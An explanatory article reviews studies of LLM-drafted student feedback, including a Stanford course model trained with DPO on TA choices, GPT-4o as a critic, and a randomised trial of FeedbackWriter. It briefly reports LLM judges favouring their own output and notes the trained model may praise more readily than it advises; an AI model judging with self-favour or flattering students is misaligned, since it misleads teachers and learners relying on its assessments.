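The tools in the Code in Place trials showed students whatever the model wrote. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech's *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* describes a system for a Stanford probability course in which an LLM drafts comments, but a teaching assistant (TA) decides what the student sees. The team then trained the model on the TAs' decisions so that its later drafts would be closer to what the course's staff wanted to say.

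A correct comment can still use the wrong terms for a course or explain a method the lecturer hasn't taught. Better prompts may not solve this. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six LLMs, each prompted in three ways, with writing teachers. Most of the models gave most of the kinds of feedback that teachers give, but in different proportions, and they adapted less than the teacher did from one draft to the next.

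### How grading produces training data

For each student's answer, the TA sees two AI-drafted comments, one from the course's own model and one from GPT-4o. She can send one unchanged, edit one, or write her own. Her choice doesn't affect the grade.

Each choice produces one or two preference pairs, which are two pieces of feedback on the same work with one marked as better. If the TA sends a draft unchanged, that draft counts as better than the other one, which makes one pair. If she edits a draft or writes something new, her text counts as better than both drafts, which makes two pairs.

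In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues had already trained a model of similar size on school maths feedback, but they used GPT-4's scores to decide which comments were better. In the Stanford course, the preferences come from people who have to grade the work anyway.

The course uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released for others to adapt. Woodrow and colleagues first trained it to imitate TAs' comments from past terms, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After each assignment, they retrained it on the new preference pairs. Each round, which they call a generation, used about 1,400 pairs on average and took seven hours on three graphics processors.

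GPT-4o first lists observations about the student's answer. Llama, the small model, then writes the comment from that list, the question, a TA's solution and the answer. So the course still depended on GPT-4o to find the mistakes. Woodrow and colleagues have published their code and prompts for other courses to use.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The training method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score text, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred text in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For a single pair, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is:

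loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of preferred text − β × log-ratio of rejected text)

A text's log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference copy. The log-ratio is 0 if training has not changed the text's probability and positive if training has made the text more likely. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model can drift from the reference copy.

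Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred comment about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected one about a third as likely (−1). The sum in the brackets is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the two log-ratios had the opposite signs, the loss would be 0.85.

The formula in Woodrow and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising it as printed would teach the model to write the comments that TAs rejected. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, because the team trained the model with a standard software library, and Scarlatos and colleagues print the same formula with the sign.

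The loss does not measure whether a comment is true or useful. If TAs tend to prefer warm, wordy comments, DPO will train the model to write warmer, wordier ones.

### Blind ratings

Ten current or former members of the course staff compared pairs of comments without knowing which model wrote each one. Each rater saw 20 pairs on each of three problems. Every pair had one comment from GPT-4o and one from either the DPO model or the earlier SFT model. Neither the DPO model nor the SFT model had been trained on these student answers.

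Raters preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% (p = 0.007). In the remaining 3%, they considered neither fit for students. On a five-point scale for insightfulness, the DPO model averaged 3.13, the SFT model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79, so imitating the course's old comments seems to have done little by itself to make feedback more insightful. The three models scored about the same for how natural they sounded.

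Raters who chose the DPO model's comments called them more specific, more relevant to the problem and more encouraging, with suggestions students could act on. These raters found GPT-4o's comments generic and occasionally harsh. Those who chose GPT-4o's comments liked their brevity and clarity, and complained that the DPO model's comments could be verbose or awkward.

This is decent evidence that the method pleases this course's staff, as its designers intended. An 8B model had caught up with a much larger one by that measure, at least when the larger model identified the issues. But raters still preferred GPT-4o two times in five, and with only ten raters, one person with strong tastes could shift the result by a few points. The raters also came from the staff whose choices had trained the model, and teachers elsewhere might not share their preferences.

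### Using GPT-4o as the critic

Human ratings take time, so Woodrow and colleagues also used a critic model, an LLM that scores feedback against a written rubric. They took the rubric from Scarlatos and colleagues and had GPT-4o apply it. Each score below is an average between 0 and 1.

| Source of feedback | Correct | Doesn't reveal the answer | Suggests improvements | Encouraging | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
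| DPO model | 0.932 | 0.980 | 0.163 | 0.989 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.229 | 0.905 | 0.664 |
| Teachers | 0.852 | 0.982 | 0.321 | 0.934 | 0.682 |

The DPO model beat GPT-4o on every measure except suggestions. The overall score is not independent evidence, because Scarlatos and colleagues calculate it from the scores for the individual qualities. A comment with any incorrect statement scores zero overall, so correctness counts for far more than the other qualities.

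GPT-4o was judging its own drafts here, and LLM judges often favour their own output. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a written rubric does not remove the bias, although some model families showed little of it. Any such bias would have helped GPT-4o's drafts, which makes the DPO model's lead over them more believable.

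The comparison with teachers is harder to trust. The critic marked about one in seven teacher comments as containing a mistake, a higher rate than for either model. The TAs may have been that careless, but when Scarlatos and colleagues checked GPT-4 against human raters, it agreed with them about correctness only 77% of the time. It tended to accept wrong comments that sounded convincing, and it rejected some valid ones. In the Stanford course, GPT-4o had also supplied the observations behind the DPO model's drafts. If it misread a student's answer, the draft could repeat the misreading and the critic could approve it, while marking down a TA who had read the answer correctly.

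The low scores for suggestions are partly due to the rubric, which Scarlatos and colleagues wrote for wrong answers. Many of the probability students had answered correctly and may have needed no suggestions. That would lower all three scores, but it doesn't explain why teachers made suggestions about twice as often as the DPO model. The DPO model was also the most encouraging of the three, so it may have learned to praise more readily than to advise.

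*The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), which Piech co-authored, reports on a workshop of 50 researchers. It notes that explanations and hints generally help students more than just being told whether an answer is right, while the evidence on praise is mixed and sometimes links it to less effort.

Woodrow and colleagues wrote a second rubric that also covered correct answers, and again used GPT-4o as the critic. Under this rubric, GPT-4o's comments were 7 times as likely as the DPO model's to be inaccurate and 8.73 times as likely to be unhelpful. Under the first rubric, they were only about twice as likely to contain errors (13.8% versus 6.8%). Because the accuracy gap varies so much between rubrics, even with the same critic, the finding that the DPO model was more accurate is more reliable than either estimate of how much more accurate it was.

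### What TAs chose when grading

The team used the system in two offerings of the course. In the first, which covered generations 1 and 2, 15 TAs graded 330 students. In the second, which covered the remaining generations, 13 TAs graded 289 students. The last column of the table shows what share of the AI drafts chosen by TAs came from the trained model, excluding comments that TAs wrote themselves.

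| Generation | TA's own comment | Course's trained model | GPT-4o | Trained model's share of AI drafts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 (DPO) | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 (DPO) | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 (DPO) | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

The table omits generation 4. In that generation, a formatting bug hid the equations in students' answers from the models, and the team had data from only two problems. The blind ratings used the generation 4 model, but Woodrow and colleagues don't say whether the bug affected the drafts in that test.

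TAs chose the trained model over GPT-4o in all three DPO generations, which fits the blind ratings. The data can't show whether the rise to 67% happened because the model improved. One TA graded each problem, and an assignment had two to four problems, so each row reflects the preferences of a few people. The problems also changed with each generation, and the students changed between generations 2 and 3.

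The first column shows that TAs usually wrote their own comments, even with two AI drafts in front of them. The team does not explain how it counted edited drafts, so some of these comments may have begun as AI drafts.

A comment that a TA writes herself produces two preference pairs, while a draft she accepts produces one. Based on the shares in the table, about 66% to 83% of the pairs in each of these generations rank a TA's own comment above an AI draft, so the model was learning mostly from how TAs write and less from which of two drafts they preferred.

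Teachers elsewhere have been much more willing to accept AI drafts. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied 117 teachers who used a platform that offered one short draft per answer. They sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited any. When teachers did edit, they often cut explanations and left a brief correction.

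The drafts on that platform may have been better suited to their task, since the teacher had already marked each answer right or wrong before the model wrote anything. Accepting a single draft is also easier than comparing two. Either way, a teacher's review is a weak safeguard if she approves nearly everything. Her approvals would also be poor training data, because a busy teacher may approve a draft that she wouldn't prefer to an alternative.

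To check fairness, Woodrow and colleagues estimated students' gender from their first names and found no significant correlation between gender and the ratings of the students' feedback. These estimates can be wrong and leave out non-binary students. Even with an overall correlation near zero, similar work could still be treated differently. The identity-label study of essay feedback tested for this directly by changing only the label.

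### A smaller model for programming

In *Aligning Small Language Models for Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Woodrow and Piech (2026) took the idea back to programming, using a model with only 3B parameters. A college can run a model that small on its own machines, which keeps students' work private and avoids paying a company for every comment. Without extra training, though, small models usually give poor feedback.

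The team gave the model a rubric and trained it with supervised learning, then reinforcement learning. They then used it in a large online programming course, where 53 TAs rated its feedback alongside that of its untrained version, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1. An LLM judge also scored the feedback.

Training cut the gap between the small model and the large one on key metrics from over 80 percentage points to 10. The untrained small model must have scored below 20%, so most of the improvement came from making a nearly useless model usable. After training, it rarely reported errors that weren't there, and TAs often rated it helpful.

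The model still missed some real problems in students' code, and Koutcheme and colleagues conclude that larger models may remain necessary for a comprehensive diagnosis. Missing a problem is probably less harmful to a beginner than inventing one, because it leaves her no worse off than before, while a comment about an imaginary bug may lead her to break working code. But if the feedback appears to cover everything, she may assume that any code it doesn't mention is correct.

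### Does better-liked feedback help students?

Neither study measured whether students learned more. Woodrow and colleagues also did not examine how students in the probability course responded to the comments. Teachers' approval is a reasonable first test, since teachers know the subject and the course, but Meyer and colleagues warn that what teachers prefer does not always match the evidence on learning.

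The closest available test comes from another team's paper, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026). It reports a randomised trial of a tool called FeedbackWriter with 354 students and 11 TAs in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Students drafted an essay, received comments and revised it. For the first essay, the team randomly assigned some TAs and their sections to FeedbackWriter and the rest to a similar screen without AI. The groups swapped for the second essay.

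FeedbackWriter goes through the grading rubric one item at a time. For each item, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether they satisfy the item and drafts a comment that hints at what is missing without giving the answer. The box for the final comment starts empty, so a TA has to insert a suggestion deliberately. TAs overruled 11.3% of the AI's judgements, and about half of the comments they sent began as AI suggestions.

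Students whose TAs had the tool produced better revisions. Lu and colleagues estimated the effect at half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) after adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other factors. The gain was about 5 points out of 100, which is closer to 0.3 of the 17-point standard deviation in final scores. Lu and colleagues presumably calculated the larger figure using the smaller variation that remained after the adjustments.

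GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same rubric procedure that had generated the suggestions. Students who received AI-assisted comments were therefore revising to fix the same kinds of gaps that the scoring was based on. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 84.6% of the individual judgements, so the scores are far from arbitrary, but blind human marks for every essay would have been a stronger test.

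The gain may also be partly due to longer feedback. TAs wrote an average of 286 words per essay with FeedbackWriter, compared with 157 without it. They spent about as long grading as before, so the tool increased the amount of feedback but did not save time.

On a quiz the day after the revised essay was due, the two groups did equally well (p = 0.31). The analysis held the quality of the revision constant, which could hide learning that came from revising better. But the team estimated that a revision scoring 5 points higher went with less than half a point more on the quiz. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising an essay once gives students too little practice with each idea. Students may also be able to follow a good comment without learning much from it, a possibility the error-message trial did not rule out.

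FeedbackWriter used GPT-4o without any training on the TAs' preferences, so the trial supports giving TAs drafts but didn't test whether DPO would add any benefit. Lu and colleagues propose training on the TAs' edits as a next step. A future offering of the probability course could test this by randomly assigning TAs to receive drafts from either the trained model or GPT-4o, then comparing their students' exam answers. Some participants in the workshop that Meyer and colleagues describe want a much larger, international randomised trial that compares several kinds of feedback at many sites.
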